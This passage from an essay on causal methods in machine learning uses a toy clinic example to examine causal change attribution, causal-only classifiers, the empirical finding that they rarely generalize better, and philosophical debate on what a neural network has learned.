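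It does help the clinic decide whether to collect new diagnoses. If the features alone had changed, the clinic could reweight its old data and retrain, but because the second term is large, it has to collect them. Feng and colleagues also assign parts of these terms to single variables, by estimating how much of the variation in performance loss across groups of patients a change in one variable would explain. This requires assuming which variables come first, for instance that family history comes before other diagnoses. They acknowledge that this would be straightforward with the true graph and that without it one can only hypothesise. Their method also provides confidence intervals, which matter when there are few labelled cases from the new setting.

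Later work has mostly improved the estimation. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) combines regression with reweighting, so its result can still be right if some of the fitted parts are wrong. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) builds on the method of Budhathoki and colleagues, and both methods still require a graph.

### Classifiers built only on causes

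If causal knowledge shows which correlations are fragile, one might use it from the start to build the classifier only on causes of the outcome. The theory is that the probability of the outcome given all its direct causes stays the same whatever happens to the other variables. In the clinic, 40% of smokers are ill with or without a cold and with or without random stains, but random stains lower the share of ill people among those with stained fingers from 34% to 25%.

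In 2016, Jonas Peters and colleagues turned this into a method for finding causes, called invariant causal prediction. It searches for sets of features that predict the outcome in the same way in several environments, and keeps the features common to all these sets. The corresponding guarantee for prediction is that, across all possible interventions on the features, however large, the causal predictor's largest error is no larger than that of any other predictor. This assumes that the features include every direct cause and that nothing changes the mechanism of the outcome itself.

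Guaranteeing worst-case accuracy can reduce accuracy in other conditions. Smoking is the only cause of disease in the clinic's model, and since just 40% of smokers are ill, the best classifier based on smoking alone never predicts disease. Its accuracy is 75%, regardless of any change in stains or coughs. The software is more accurate by 8.7 percentage points now and by 3.75 when stains are random, but less accurate by 11.25 when stains are random and the cold has arrived. If stains stayed as they were, more than 46% of healthy people would have to cough for the causal classifier to be more accurate.

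Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether real shifts are large enough for this to matter. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from more than one domain, such as different regions or groups of people. They trained models in some domains and tested them both there and in another. For each task they sorted the features with the help of published research:

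- Causal features almost certainly affect the outcome, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- Arguably causal features include these and any others that plausibly affect the outcome.
- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and having smoked in the past. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people often change what they eat after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

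| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the old and the new domains, within statistical error. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common class, as the smoking classifier does. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy in the new domain as the models with every feature, and significantly more in seven tasks. The only exception was hospital mortality, where the causal model lost less because it always predicted the more common class.

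Algorithms designed to find stable relationships, such as Invariant Risk Minimization, did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. The causal discovery algorithm PC identified causes of the outcome in only 4 of 14 tasks, and one of its supposed causes of unemployment was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year.

Part of the result may be due to the number of features, since a model with 5 features is at a disadvantage against one with 7,491. The results for anti-causal features support this. Models using only these features did about as well in the original domain as always predicting the more common class, and in two of five tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain, much as the theory would suggest. Yet adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. Nastl and Hardt also tested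 500 random subsets of features per task to see whether a smaller set would be more accurate. Almost none were more accurate than the full set. The exceptions came from a task about whether students answer a question correctly, and all of them left out the skill that the question tested, which is surely a cause of the answer.

They say the results contradict the idea that the theory's assumptions hold in data like these, not the theory itself. They suggest that social scientists won't be surprised. Causal relationships can vary from place to place too. For example, smaller classes seem to have improved learning in Tennessee, but much less in California.

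They also offer a simple reason why using all the features might work. If the domains are reweighted versions of one another, and the weights depend only on the features, the best classifier in one domain is the best in all. If the weights also depend on the outcome, this can fail, as it does in the clinic. Random stains there change only how common each combination of finger stains, cough and disease is, but the best rule changes from "both signs" to "cough alone".

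### Replies to the negative result

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that many of the supposedly causal features were unstable. They found that, in the three tasks where the causal models had done worst compared with other models, race, place of birth and age were among the features whose relationship to the outcome changed most between domains. For many non-causal features, that relationship barely changed. Since a true causal mechanism should stay the same across domains, they conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified features or had data that lacked important common causes.

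This reply explains the result well, but it is a poor defence of causal features as a practical tool. Nastl and Hardt used published research and, for the medical data, advice from a practitioner. If that isn't enough to find features with a stable relationship to the outcome, a hospital or a bank will rarely do better. The reply could also make the theory impossible to refute, because any causal feature that turns out to be unstable can count as misclassified or confounded.

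Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which a causal predictor wins. The data follow

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature and r stands for several non-causal ones. They trained linear models with s = 1. When s stayed at 1, the model with all the features was more accurate, and when s became −1, the model with x alone was. But r appears in the equation that generates y, just as x does, so read as a structural equation it makes r a cause as well. The simulation shows that stable features are better than features whose effect reverses, which nobody disputes, and it doesn't connect stability with causation.

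Their other points are stronger. A mild shift may not cancel the advantage of non-causal features, and a badly measured cause may predict worse than a well-measured symptom. Symptoms can also be stable wherever people will use the model. For example, a cough is an effect of lung disease, but illness makes people cough in much the same way in most cities.

In 2012, Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues argued that predicting causes from effects differs from predicting effects from causes in what one can learn from cases without a diagnosis. The share of people who cough helps in estimating how many are ill, but the share who smoke doesn't help in estimating how dangerous smoking is. If p is the share of ill people, the share who cough is 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.7p. If only 23.5% of people cough in another town, p must be 5%, and the chance that a person with a cough is ill falls from 60%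 to 19%. The clinic could adjust its software for that town without diagnosing anyone there.

The adjustment depends on the causal assumption that only the disease differs between the towns. During the cold, 67.5% of people cough, and the same formula would imply that 68% are ill, although the true figure is still 25%. Nobody could detect this mistake from data on coughing alone, however much they collected.

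Common causes, whether hidden or recorded, create a further problem for prediction from effects. *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks* (2020) argues, for linear models, that a learner affected by confounding often gives unstable predictions when the test data shift. It proposes simulating features, in both the training and test data, that contain only the outcome's direct effect. For the clinic, this would keep the cough but remove stained fingers, because the disease doesn't stain them. The software would lose 1.2 points of accuracy now and save 3.75 points if stains became random. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely stains are to change, which in turn depends on people's smoking and washing habits.

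A user with a few labelled cases from the new setting can use them to choose between models. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study this for linear regression. In their example, a model for skin cancer can use two causes and two symptoms, and it has to work for people with a different skin tone. The new skin tone is known to affect the first symptom and may affect the second. Causal knowledge therefore leaves two candidate models, one that uses only the causes and one that also uses the second symptom. The user can train both on the large old dataset and choose between them with the new cases.

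They prove that this works when Δ, the difference in error between the candidates, is large enough. The required number of new cases grows in proportion to 1/Δ, provided that the old dataset is large and the features haven't shifted too far. If Δ is too small for the number of new cases, no algorithm can reliably benefit from choosing between the candidates. They also show that, in linear causal models, large shifts lead to large differences between candidates. So partial causal knowledge is most useful when a lot has changed, which agrees with the clinic's figures and with Nastl and Hardt's failure to find a benefit in ordinary datasets. Causal knowledge also has a more modest role here, which is to shorten the list of models worth trying.

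### What the classifier has learned

All of the clinic's calculations used the rule "stained fingers and cough". A neural network's rule may be unknown, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters. Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that the understanding people can gain from a model is limited by "a lack of scientific and empirical evidence supporting the link" between the model and its target (quoted in Boge and Mosig), rather than by the model's complexity. On her account, a network that recognises skin cancer in photographs can improve understanding because doctors already have good evidence that the look of a mole is connected with cancer. There is no such evidence for a network said to detect people's sexual orientation from their faces, and using a simpler network would not provide it.

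Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart objected in the same year that not understanding the network itself is a serious obstacle. Boge and Mosig quote them as saying that researchers "do not fully understand which features the DNN [deep neural network] picks up on". Evidence that moles are connected with cancer is of limited use if the network may be responding to something else in the photograph.

Boge and Mosig distinguish between how a network works and what it has found in the data. They argue that a person can be ignorant of one without being ignorant of the other, and that ignorance of what the network has found concerns its link to the target. This seems right, and it narrows the dispute. Suppose the clinic replaced its software with a network of a million parameters that followed the same rule. Four test entries would still reveal the rule. Sullivan is right that complexity is harmless in this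 case, because the accuracy would be as easy to explain as before, even if nobody could say what any single parameter did.

Now suppose the clinic uses photographs of patients and recordings of their coughs. The photographs show stained fingers in 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, and a lighter in the shirt pocket in the same proportions. One network uses the fingers and the cough, and another uses the lighter and the cough. Both are right 83.7% of the time. The evidence that smoking causes the disease is equally good in both cases, and it explains why either sign would be informative. But if a new soap cleaned everyone's fingers, the first network would never predict disease and its accuracy would drop to 75%, while the second would stay at 83.7%.

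Evidence about the world, including the evidence of mechanisms that Williamson's note brings into XAI, therefore can't explain a particular network's accuracy by itself. It explains why there was a correlation to learn, but someone also has to show that the network learned that correlation and not another. Räz and Beisbart are right to insist on this, although showing it only requires knowing what the network responds to, which experiments on its inputs can often establish. A network that classifies photographs has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the answer will usually be less certain than for the four entries.

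Explaining the accuracy of Caruana's pneumonia model required both kinds of evidence. Inspecting the model showed what it had learned about asthma, and knowing about the intensive care explained why this made its predictions more accurate at that hospital. Knowing about the care also gave researchers a reason to expect worse predictions for patients outside the hospital. Nastl and Hardt name this as a task where causal methods may yet prove useful.
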